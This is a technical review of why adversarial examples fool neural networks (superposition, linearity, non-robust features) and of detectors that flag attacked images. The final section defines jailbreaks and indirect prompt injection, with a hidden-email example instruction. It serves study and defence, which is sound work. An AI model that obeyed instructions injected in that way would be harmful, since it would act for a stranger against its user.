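| | Evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 | h | Scores for classes 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50, 0.40, 0 | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.50, 0.40, −0.07 |
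| Attacked | 0.47, 0.43, 0.04 | (0.44, 0.46) | 0.44, 0.46, 0.01 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now predicts class 2. If class 3 had its own dimension, the scores would equal the evidence and the prediction would still be correct.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula's direction with attacks found by *projected gradient descent* (PGD). This method repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the network's error, and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds a set limit. The attacks had a cosine similarity with the formula's direction of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes had a cosine similarity of about zero.

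In August 2026, a separate group repeated these toy experiments and got cosines of 1.00 in all three cases. They let the search continue until it found the best change, whereas the original work stopped once the answer flipped. For a harder comparison, they also looked at only the random changes that succeeded as attacks. These had an average cosine of 0.64 with the formula's direction in the smallest network and 0.21 in the largest.

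High cosines between the attacks and the predicted directions are expected, because the network is linear and PGD follows a gradient that the formula largely describes. In the replication, attacks also pointed in the predicted direction when the network had room to keep all its classes at right angles, but they failed to make it misclassify inputs. The evidence for superposition therefore has to come from how often attacks succeed.

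### Removing the bottleneck

When Stevinson and colleagues gave their network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular class directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size they tried. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. In another test, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

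They also varied the number of classes per dimension. The table gives the percentage of inputs the network classified correctly after an attack of size 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
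| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Accuracy falls as crowding increases in every column. The replicators attribute their higher figures in two dimensions to training for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. They also used a stronger attack, with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts, which lowered some of their other figures. The original paper describes this attack, but its released code does not include it.

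Stevinson and colleagues also concluded that more dimensions give more robustness at the same level of crowding. The replication clearly supports this only at four classes per dimension.

### Why attacks transfer

An attack designed for one network often works on another, even one with a different architecture or training set. Szegedy and colleagues reported this when they first documented adversarial examples, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). One possible reason is that the formula for the best attack depends only on dot products between the network's vectors, which don't change when all the vectors are rotated together. Two networks with the same arrangement of features, up to a rotation, therefore have the same best attacks.

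Stevinson and colleagues tested this with three kinds of training data. In the first, evidence for each class appeared independently. In the second, classes came in pairs that appeared together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours on the ring often appeared together. For each kind, they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed, and measured each pair's similarity by correlating the two networks' tables of cosines between classes. The similarities below are for six classes in two dimensions.

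| Training data | Similarity between networks | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

The more the data restricted the arrangement, the more similar the networks became and the more often attacks transferred. The replication found the same trend, though its figures for paired and ring data differed because it used different settings.

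Stevinson and colleagues explain the arrangements by *interference avoidance*, in which features that often appear together move to right angles with each other. The replicators found that this depends on how many dimensions are available, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy model. With enough dimensions, paired features stayed nearly perpendicular. In the narrowest networks, they merged into a shared direction as they appeared together more often.

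### Attacks on image classifiers

In an image classifier, the attacker can change only the pixels, and many nonlinear layers separate them from the class scores. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and placed a narrow layer just before the scores. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the change in pixels pushed the score of each class c, and compared the results with the predicted pattern, w_c · (w_target − w_source), which depends only on the last layer's weights. They left out the source and target classes because including them would have inflated the match.

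In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the altered pixels also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The overall results were:

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average size of cosine between classes | Correlation between the two lists | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
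| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls as the layer widens, as Stevinson and colleagues expected. The trend also appeared with other datasets and architectures. Low accuracy doesn't explain it, because a ResNet-50 kept 94.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the layer had only two dimensions, and its correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as the layer widened.

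Some of the fall would happen anyway, because there are fewer possible directions for an attack in a narrow layer. The average cosine between a random push that favours the target over the source and the best direction is 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. Attacks should therefore match the predicted pattern better in a narrower layer, even if they are far from optimal.

The last column is a bigger problem for the theory. In the toy network, removing the bottleneck stopped every attack. Here, widening the layer cut the average overlap by four-fifths but barely improved accuracy under attack. The share of ordinary-image accuracy lost under attack rose slightly, from about 80 to 85 per cent.

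Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to answer a different objection, that narrow networks are more fragile in general. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images fell from 77.2 to 50.2 per cent, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. This is a reasonable answer, but the figures also suggest that overlap between class directions has more effect on which other classes an attack disturbs than on whether the attack succeeds. Accuracy under attack was already very low, so a weaker attack might have revealed a difference. The experiment also did not control overlaps in earlier layers, which could matter.

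A network can have an effective bottleneck without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions at different levels of *weight decay*, a standard penalty on large weights. As they raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to cover 95 per cent of the variation in activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that ordinary training methods may create vulnerabilities by accident, but they infer this from a change in the pattern of the attacks rather than a measured fall in robustness.

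Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds had similar overlaps between classes, such as "cat" near "dog". This could help explain why attacks on image classifiers transfer from one network to another. However, when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100 per cent and the order of the classes varied randomly between seeds. If shared overlaps explain transfer, attacks should transfer less well among these networks.

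### Does making a network robust reduce superposition?

*Adversarial training* teaches a network to give the correct answer on attacked inputs. If overlap makes attacks possible, this training should reduce the overlap. Gorton and Lewis tested this prediction in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), using toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions.

Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. But vulnerability dropped when features formed pairs of opposite directions, possibly because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so many small false readings cannot add up.

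They then trained new networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, which lowered the number of features per dimension. Average interference between features was about twice as high in ordinary networks as in adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

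Nobody can set the amount of superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis looked for indirect signs. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition, since they know of no other change that would have this effect.

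Even if that is right, less superposition may not be what makes the network robust. Adversarial training might teach a network to ignore fragile details. It would then have fewer features to store, and superposition would fall as a side effect.

Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD attacks raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage of the ResNet18 from 126 to 351, while a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128. The PGD result fits an attack that works through many small overlaps, but an autoencoder might activate more features for any unfamiliar input. Testing random changes of the same size would help to separate these possibilities.

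Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They measured the share pᵢ of an autoencoder's total activity that belongs to each feature and computed

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

They call F the number of *effective features*. Four equally active features give an F of 4. If one of them accounts for 70 per cent of the activity and the others for 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

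Adversarial training as much as doubled F in networks that had to distinguish only two classes, but reduced it by up to 60 per cent in networks that had to distinguish ten. Wider networks tended to gain effective features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, while one with little room has to lose some. Gorton and Lewis's classifiers had to distinguish 1,000 classes, so they may have had little room. The two measures also differ, because F counts features without measuring the angles between them. A network could therefore gain features and still reduce the overlaps that attackers use. But the results show that a network doesn't always have to store fewer features to become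 robust.

### Making a 5 from a 3 and a 0

Most adversarial attacks use changes that look like noise. In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley built one from recognisable parts. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network computes up to 128 features, then splits into two branches. One branch classifies the digit directly from the features. The other compresses the features into two dimensions, recovers them with a ReLU, and passes them to the same final layer.

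On ordinary digits, the direct branch was 95.8 per cent accurate and the compressed branch 94.3 per cent. Nearly 40 features shared the two dimensions, and the features for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0. Adding a feature for 3 to a feature for 0 should therefore produce an activation that the network classifies as a 5.

Wilkinson and Anley added together the images that most strongly activate one feature of each kind. The compressed branch confidently classified the combined image as a 5, while the direct branch responded only weakly, with 3 scoring highest. They then drew a combination of a 3 and a 0 by hand, using only the darkest and lightest pixel values, and the compressed branch again classified it as a 5.

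Because both branches start from the same features, the compression must cause the false 5. The drawing isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, though, because it is a mixture of a 3 and a 0 rather than a slightly altered digit, and the mixture has no obviously correct label.

To see whether larger models might have the same weakness, Wilkinson and Anley examined a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features for a Gemma 2 language model. On average, a feature had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with its closest neighbour and 0.25 with its 27th closest. They calculate that any four of these 27 neighbours could together produce as high a reading as the target feature.

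Wilkinson and Anley don't know how many of these overlaps come from related meanings. If the four nearest neighbours of "bomb" were other words for explosives, activating them would hardly disguise the subject. The cosines also compare the directions that write features, not the ones that later layers use to read them. An attacker would also have to get the model's attention to bring the unrelated features together at one token. Wilkinson and Anley did not attempt an attack on a language model.

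### Rival explanations

Several other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition. They differ in what they expect to make a network more robust.

| Explanation | Why a small change works | What should make attacks harder |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | False readings from overlapping features add up | Moving features closer to right angles |
| Linearity | Small effects from thousands of pixels add up | Making the output less sensitive to each pixel |
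| Fragile patterns in the data | The change adds a real but faint sign of another class | Removing such patterns from the training images |
| Shape of the class regions | Every image lies close to every class's region | Shrinking the regions |

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the linearity explanation in 2014. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker changes each number by 0.03 and the weights average 0.02 in absolute value, a linear score can change by up to 3,072 × 0.03 × 0.02, or about 1.8, even if it measures a single feature that overlaps with no others.

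Stevinson and colleagues reply that linearity makes attacks possible but superposition determines which directions are sensitive. Their toy network without a bottleneck is linear and still resists attacks. However, every input in that task is evidence for a class, so an attacker has no irrelevant details to exploit. A photograph has thousands of pixels that an attacker can alter slightly without changing what it shows. The toy result is therefore weak evidence about the role of linearity in image classifiers.

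Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to *non-robust features*, patterns in images that help predict the correct class but that a small change can reverse. They altered training images slightly so that an ordinary network mistook each for another class, then relabelled each image with that wrong class. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images well. The small changes must therefore have contained real information about the assigned classes, such as "cat".

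In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. Limited network capacity alone is a poor explanation for this result, because the researchers changed the data and not the network's size. They argue that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn the same fragile patterns.

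Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can also explain the mislabelled images, because an attack combines features that are useful in themselves. The new network could then learn something real from the combination. But Stevinson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit the data explanation better. When they reduced the overlap between classes but kept the images the same, the networks remained about equally vulnerable.

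*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples also have other causes, and cite attacks by Nakkiran that don't use non-robust features.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to separate attacks that exploit patterns in the data from those that exploit a *bug*, a weakness of one particular network. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different random seeds and measured how much an attack on the original changed the copies' average answer. They took a large change as a sign that the attack used patterns in the data, and little change as a sign of a bug. Weak attacks often exploited bugs, while stronger ones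 mostly exploited patterns in the data.

Attacks that the researchers designed not to transfer were also fragile. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, about 86 per cent of the attacked images returned to their original label, while images from ordinary attacks kept their false label about 95 per cent of the time.

This test can't establish whether superposition is responsible. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, every successful attack relied on interference, but between 5 and 98 per cent of attacks transferred, depending on the data. Crawford and colleagues' method would therefore class some attacks that exploit superposition as bugs and others as uses of the data. Researchers would need to compare the copies' internal geometry as well as their answers.

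The fourth explanation concerns the regions of *input* space that a network assigns to each class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90 per cent confident that it belonged to a given class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied along about 10. A region that extends along nearly every dimension passes close to almost any image, so a small change can move the image into it.

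Across 18 networks, robust accuracy tended to rise as the dimension of these regions fell, but even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions. In CLIP, the region for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

Part of the result comes from the method. Random noise varies along every dimension, so if a tiny adjustment is enough to change the network's classification, the final images will also vary along nearly every dimension. The high dimension may then mostly reflect how close the region was to the starting noise. Mathematical arguments about high-dimensional space also depend on the data. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable for some distributions, and a proof that they are avoidable when each class occupies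 a small enough part of the space.

The explanations can also be combined. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the boundaries between classes are nearly flat close to real images, so the smallest change that crosses a boundary is roughly perpendicular to it. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that overlapping features help determine the orientation of those boundaries. Similarly, an attack could add fragile patterns to an image, and overlaps could determine which other feature readings those patterns disturb.

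### From classes to concepts

Stevinson and colleagues studied class directions because these can be read from the weights of the last layer. Concepts inside a network, such as "wheel" or "fur", aren't labeled in this way. An attack may first create a false "wheel" in an early layer and then change the final answer to "car". To follow that process, researchers first have to find the inner features, which is itself uncertain.

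In a preliminary experiment on a CLIP vision model, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and checked whether attacks still worked. When they did this in layer 2, 5 or 8, the model still misclassified at least 98 per cent of the attacked images. In layer 11, the model recovered the correct answer for 11 per cent of attacked images, but also began to misclassify 14 per cent of ordinary ones. The autoencoder's features therefore preserve most of what makes an attack work, but the experiment does not establish that the attack works through overlaps between those features.

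Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. Superposition may matter most in networks with little capacity. To measure its effect in ordinary networks, researchers would have to reduce the overlap between features, keep the training data and accuracy the same, and test whether attacks become harder. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this, but the penalty on overlapping features that Miller and colleagues applied to Gemma 2 2B might provide one.

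## Can concept geometry reveal an adversarial image?

An adversarial image must change a network's activations somewhere, or the network's answer would stay the same. Several groups have tried to detect attacks by looking for that change. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a lemon so that a classifier labels it a tomato, while a person still sees a lemon. The concepts read from the network's activations may conflict, for example if an early layer's activations indicate an oval and the last layer's indicate a sphere. They may also differ greatly from those of ordinary pictures, for example by combining "tomato" with "yellow", which is rare for real tomatoes.

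A detector turns such oddities into a score and flags every image whose score is above a threshold. It isn't given the picture's original class, lemon, so it has to compare the readings with those of ordinary images in general, or with those of real examples of the class the network predicts. Its *detection rate* is the share of attacked images it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless images it flags.

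### What attacks do to concepts, layer by layer

In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) studied five image classifiers. They took 50 photographs from each of eight classes, such as taxi, zebra and banana, and used three kinds of attack to make each network misclassify each photograph as each of the other seven classes. This produced 42,000 altered images. The cosine similarity between an altered image's activations and those of its original fell faster and faster with depth in the network. In the last layers of two networks, it was about 0.2 for the attacks that changed the images most.

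The researchers also looked for concepts in late layers by rewriting the activations as sums of a few directions. When they altered images of fire trucks so that a ResNet18 classified them as taxis, the windscreen concept responded to different parts of the image than before, and a concept for the bottom of the cab dropped from first to third in importance. Under one attack, a new direction appeared that nobody could interpret.

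The changes were also fairly concentrated in a small share of the available directions. Depending on the network and the attack, between 0.3 and 11.5 per cent of the directions accounted for half of their variance. Moving an activation along one or two of the main directions could change the predicted class. These directions depended mostly on the target class, so attacks that made a network classify images of vehicles, animals or fruit as taxis changed its activations in similar directions.

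A detector can't repeat the comparison with the original image, which it never sees. If an altered image of a fire truck produces the activations of an ordinary taxi, the detector can't tell that they are far from the original's. Mikriukov and colleagues left detection to future work.

One way around this is to compare how different layers of the model represent the same image. In a small, early-stage experiment, researchers trained linear probes for simple concepts in every layer of a CLIP vision model that classified fruit and vegetables. As an attack shifted the model's classification of a lemon image to tomato, the layer 11 reading for "ovaloid" fell and the one for "sphere" rose. The "sphere" reading didn't change in layers 0 and 6. When an attack shifted the classification from lemon to banana, the "yellow" reading stayed the same in all three layers, as it should, since both fruits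 are yellow.

The researchers suggested looking for concept readings that appear in one layer and vanish in a later one. In one attacked image, a concept's reading was 0.35 in layer 4, 0.8 in layer 8 and 0 in layer 10. But they reported no detection rate and weren't sure their probes measured the intended concepts. The "sphere" probe also worked better in later layers on ordinary images, so some disagreement between layers is normal.

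Adversarial attacks can disturb activations even in early layers. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, trained an autoencoder that gives each named concept, such as "beard", a score between 0 and 1. They measured the *entropy* of the scores, which is low when the scores are close to 0 or 1 and high when they are near 0.5. In a vision transformer that classified faces, a simple attack raised the average entropy from 0.249 to 0.320 in layer 0 and from 0.223 to 0.379 in layer 4. On ImageNet photographs, the same attack lowered the average entropy in layer 0 from 0.225 to 0.171. A detector that relies on early layers to represent the original image accurately could therefore fail.

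### When an altered orange reads as a lemon

*Explanations as Defense*, a set of slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory (Moore, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2021), starts from the idea that an attack people can't see should leave the concepts of the true class unchanged. If a network mistakes an orange for a lemon, it should still detect the concepts of an orange, and the mismatch between those concepts and the predicted label would reveal the attack.

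They tested this on a ResNet with four kinds of attack, using linear probes for concepts such as "yellow" and "spheroid". For each concept, they compared the probe's readings on the original images, the attacked images and real images of the class the network predicted after the attack. The results suggested that attacks on ordinary networks can change which concepts the probes detect, so an orange mistaken for a lemon may also read as yellow. Such an attack is harder to detect because the readings match the wrong prediction.

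This evidence is preliminary. The attacks only had to produce some wrong answer, and on ImageNet such attacks tend to end in a similar class, as with orange and lemon. Turning an orange into a bus might leave a larger mismatch. But the result fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that the small changes an attack makes carry real information about the class the image is mistaken for. If so, a detector has to find a remaining difference between an attacked orange and a real lemon, and that difference may not be a concept people have a name for.

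### How DNN-GP works

*DNN-GP* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) describes a detector that learns its own concepts instead of using named ones. It learns them from clean images in five steps.

1. A separate network learns to compress and rebuild clean images. For CIFAR-10, it turns each image into an 8 × 8 grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a list of 512. These entries are the "concepts".
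2. Many entries go unused at first. The researchers therefore group all the grid vectors into 512 clusters, make the cluster centres the new entries, and train the network again.
3. For a new image, the detector records which concept is nearest in each cell of the grid, and how far away it is.
4. It joins the two grids, adds summary figures such as the average and largest distance, and uses PCA to shorten the result.
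5. A *one-class* classifier, trained only on clean images, draws a boundary around them in this shorter space. The detector flags everything outside.

An attack might change a patch's distance from its nearest concept, or which concept is nearest. With only two concepts, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a clean patch at (0.9, 0.1) is a Euclidean distance of 0.14 from the first. If an attack moves the patch to (0.6, 0.5), the first concept is still the nearest, but the distance rises to 0.64. If the attack moves it to (0.4, 0.7), the nearest concept also changes.

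On CIFAR-10, DNN-GP detected 99.8 to 100 per cent of attacked images, with a false positive rate of 4 per cent. The six attacks included PGD and the simpler FGSM, which changes all the pixels in a single step. C&W searches for the smallest change that fools the network, and DeepFool pushes an image just across the nearest class boundary. The other two, JSMA and the pixel attack, alter selected pixels. The paper also reports nearly 100 per cent detection with under 5 per cent false positives on handwritten digits (MNIST) and faces (CelebA).

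The false positive rate depends partly on a setting the researchers chose. They allowed the one-class classifier to leave up to about 4 per cent of the clean training images outside its boundary, and about 4 per cent of the clean test images also fell outside it.

These results are strong, but they are weak evidence about the concepts in the classifier under attack, because DNN-GP doesn't use that classifier's activations. It uses a different network to measure whether a picture is unusual. It also flagged every image in a test of noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures, with no check on whether the classifier had misclassified them. A detector that flags every blurred photograph would raise many more false alarms in everyday use than on a clean test set.

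The 99.8 per cent detection rate for DeepFool images is also surprising, because their features differed so little from those of clean images. A strong FGSM attack changed the nearest concept in about two-thirds of the 64 cells, but DeepFool changed it in fewer than two on average. The distances for DeepFool images overlapped with those for clean ones, and the two sets of feature values had nearly identical distributions in a statistical test. A classifier that combines many features could still tell the images apart, but the result needs independent replication.

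### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Detectors have used distances in activation space since at least 2018, when Kimin Lee and colleagues scored images by their *Mahalanobis distance* from clean data. This measure gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean data vary little. A deviation of 0.3 counts as 3 if the feature normally varies by 0.1, but as only 0.3 if it normally varies by 1. That year, Xingjun Ma and colleagues used *local intrinsic dimensionality*, an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill near an image. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, that method missed every C&W attack.

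Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What's Pulling the Strings?*, combine the Mahalanobis distance with concepts expressed in words. Their detector, ConceptLens, gives a separate vision-language model the image and a sentence containing the attacked classifier's chosen label, such as "this is an image of a bird". It measures how well the image and sentence match, how confidently the model can fill in words removed from the sentence, and which parts of the image the model connects with those words. It then flags images whose results are far from those of clean images. The table compares ConceptLens with DNN-GP on CIFAR-10, using each paper's own figures.

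| Attack | DNN-GP | ConceptLens |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, pixel changes up to 8/255 | 100% | 93% |
| JSMA | 99.9% | 96.5% |
| Pixel attack | 100% | 90% |
| C&W | 100% | 66% |
| DeepFool | 99.8% | 52.5% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 0.5–1.5% |

ConceptLens would catch more attacks if it allowed as many false alarms as DNN-GP. Still, its two lowest scores are for attacks that change the image as little as possible, which suggests that it relies partly on visible damage to the image. The size of the change should matter little if ConceptLens worked mainly by detecting a mismatch between, for example, an aeroplane and the word "bird". However, small attacks may also lead to more similar classes, where the mismatch is less obvious.

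*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) examines the internal activity of the model under attack, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Its detector, SAEgis, uses a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. The researchers pick the 256 features whose activity rises most when an image is attacked, and flag any image that activates unusually many of them. They needed at least 128 features for stable results, which suggests that an attack has weak effects on many features rather than a clear effect on one.

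The most useful layers were two early ones in the vision encoder and one that passes the image to the language model. Early vision layers mostly represent edges and textures, so their features may respond to the attack's texture rather than to a false "tomato" concept. The researchers also chose features using an older attack and tested them on newer ones. Features from the first vision layer still worked well, but those from the later one did much worse.

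Ding and colleagues used the entropy of their concept scores to detect attacked images. The AUC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, was between 0.87 and 0.97. They tested only FGSM, one of the simplest attacks. Images that the network misclassified without any attack also tended to have high entropy. In two of the ResNet's layers on the face data, these images had higher entropy than attacked ones. In the layer they used for the ResNet on ImageNet, attacks raised the average entropy only from 0.185 to 0.186, which makes the AUC of 0.87 there hard to explain.

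*Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, a master's thesis by Rezaei (2026), measures how much of an activation lies along the directions that a layer's weights amplify least. This measure helped detect APGD attacks, an improved form of PGD. FAB and Square attacks were harder to detect because their scores overlapped more with those of clean images.

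Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, report the lowest false positive rate of the detectors in this group. They take CLIP's summary vector for the image after layers 4, 8 and 12 and train three small classifiers on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. They average the three scores and set the threshold using 50,000 clean photographs. A fourth classifier, with a flat boundary, must agree before the detector flags an image. In repeated trials, this check removed about 62 per cent of the false alarms, and the detector missed hardly any additional attacks.

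VoteAlign raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 clean test images (0.027 per cent). It caught 99.48 to 100 per cent of successful attacks across five kinds of attack. Wan and Yang set the other detectors' thresholds to aim for at most 0.1 per cent false positives, and most did badly. The best of them, TTP, caught 95.6 per cent of PGD attacks but only 59.1 per cent of another kind. A recent detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality caught 22.3 and 12.6 per cent of the same two kinds, but it had only 256 training pairs.

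VoteAlign was trained on attacks of the same maximum size as those in the test, so it might detect larger or smaller changes less reliably. It also has no concepts that a person could name. Its success shows that CLIP's activations contain a clear sign of these attacks, but that sign may be unrelated to whether CLIP represents lemons as round.

*FeatureLens* (2025), by contrast, detects adversarial images from properties of the image and ignores the model's activations. The paper cites theoretical work suggesting that detecting attacks is about as hard as classifying attacked images correctly. If so, concept geometry is unlikely to offer an easy solution to the problem of robustness.

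### Why most alarms could be false

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose one image in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. A million images then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless images. The detector flags 99 of the attacks and 49,995 of the harmless images, so only about one alarm in 506 is real.

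In general, if a share p of images are attacks, t is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = t p / (t p + f (1 − p))

The table applies this to the published figures, again assuming one attack in 10,000 images.

| Detector | Real alarms per million images | False alarms per million images | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 5% false positives | 99 | 49,995 | 1 in 506 |
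| DNN-GP on CIFAR-10 | 100 | 39,996 | 1 in 401 |
| ConceptLens against C&W | 66 | 14,999 | 1 in 228 |
| VoteAlign against PGD | 100 | 270 | 1 in 3.7 |

Tests usually hide this problem because they contain as many attacked images as clean ones. In such a test, 95 per cent of the first detector's alarms would be real. If only one image in 100 were an attack, one in six of its alarms would be real.

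Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Running a slower second check on 5 per cent of images may be practical, but asking a person to look at 50,000 pictures to find 99 attacks probably isn't.

### What a convincing test would look like

If one image in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack still needs a false positive rate of about 0.01 per cent for half of its alarms to be real. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean images, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm. DNN-GP's test on CIFAR-10 used only 500 originals. SAEgis set its threshold using 100 clean images, so the two or three strangest pictures largely determined the threshold. Wan and Yang's test is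 large enough to put the true rate below 0.0372 per cent for images like the ones they used.

The clean images should also be realistic and include blurred, rotated and compressed photographs, unusual objects, and pictures that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Otherwise, a detector that only flags unfamiliar or difficult images could appear to detect attacks. VoteAlign's false positive rate on a set of texture photographs was 0.25 per cent, or 5 in 2,000, at a looser threshold than in the main test. Researchers should fix the threshold before the test and report how many attacks the detector catches at that threshold, because the AUC can be high even when the detector performs badly at very low false positive rates.

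The attacks should include types and sizes that were not used to build the detector, especially the small changes that ConceptLens often missed. Some should aim at a chosen class, so that researchers can compare, for example, an orange altered to be classified as a lemon with real lemons. According to *GraphRectify* (2026), attackers who take a detector into account have often bypassed detectors that looked reliable against fixed attacks. Wang and colleagues tried such attacks on DNN-GP and report that fewer than 1 per cent succeeded, but a convincing test would come from an independent group trying to defeat the detector. Wan and Yang tested VoteAlign only with attacks on the classifier.

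Finally, a test of *concept* geometry needs a control that doesn't use concepts, such as a detector that reads the same layers along random directions or uses the whole activation. The SAEgis experiments include a whole-activation control, which compares each image's activation with the average clean activation and the average attacked one. When the training and test images came from the same collection, this control did about as well as the sparse features. When they came from different collections, such as everyday photographs and medical images, its precision fell to about 70 per cent on average, while sparse features combined from several layers mostly kept both precision and recall above 90 per cent. Each test used only 100 clean and 100 attacked images.

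## Can concept geometry reveal manipulated or harmful text?

Attacks on language models rarely try to be invisible, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount the way they can brighten a pixel slightly. Replacing one token with another moves its starting vector all the way to a different point, and a reader can usually see the change. Most attacks keep the purpose of a harmful request and reword it until the model complies.

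A *jailbreak* is a harmful request disguised, for example as role-play, to get a model to answer something it would normally refuse. An *indirect prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in a document, web page or email that the model processes. A list of suspicious words won't catch an injected instruction that looks harmless, such as "Send this file to Anna", which would be an ordinary request from the user but is an attack if it comes from a stranger's email. Researchers have looked for both kinds of attack in the overall shape of a model's activations and in conflicts between named concepts.

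### Clusters and loops

*Persistent homology* describes the shape of a set of points without choosing any axes. It draws a line between every two points closer than some distance, and fills in a triangle whenever three points all have lines between them. As the distance grows, clusters merge, and loops form and then fill in. The method records the distances at which each cluster and loop appears and disappears.

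Suppose four points form a square at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and a fifth point is at (3, 0).

| Distance | What happens | Clusters | Open loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No points are joined | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | The sides of the square appear | 2 | 1 |
| 1.41 | The diagonals appear and fill in the square | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | The fifth point joins the rest | 1 | 0 |

Each merger ends one cluster, so three clusters end at 1 and one at 2, for an average of 1.25. The loop lasts from 1 to 1.41. If all the points were twice as far apart, both the average and the loop's lifetime would double, so these numbers depend on the points' spacing as well as their shape.

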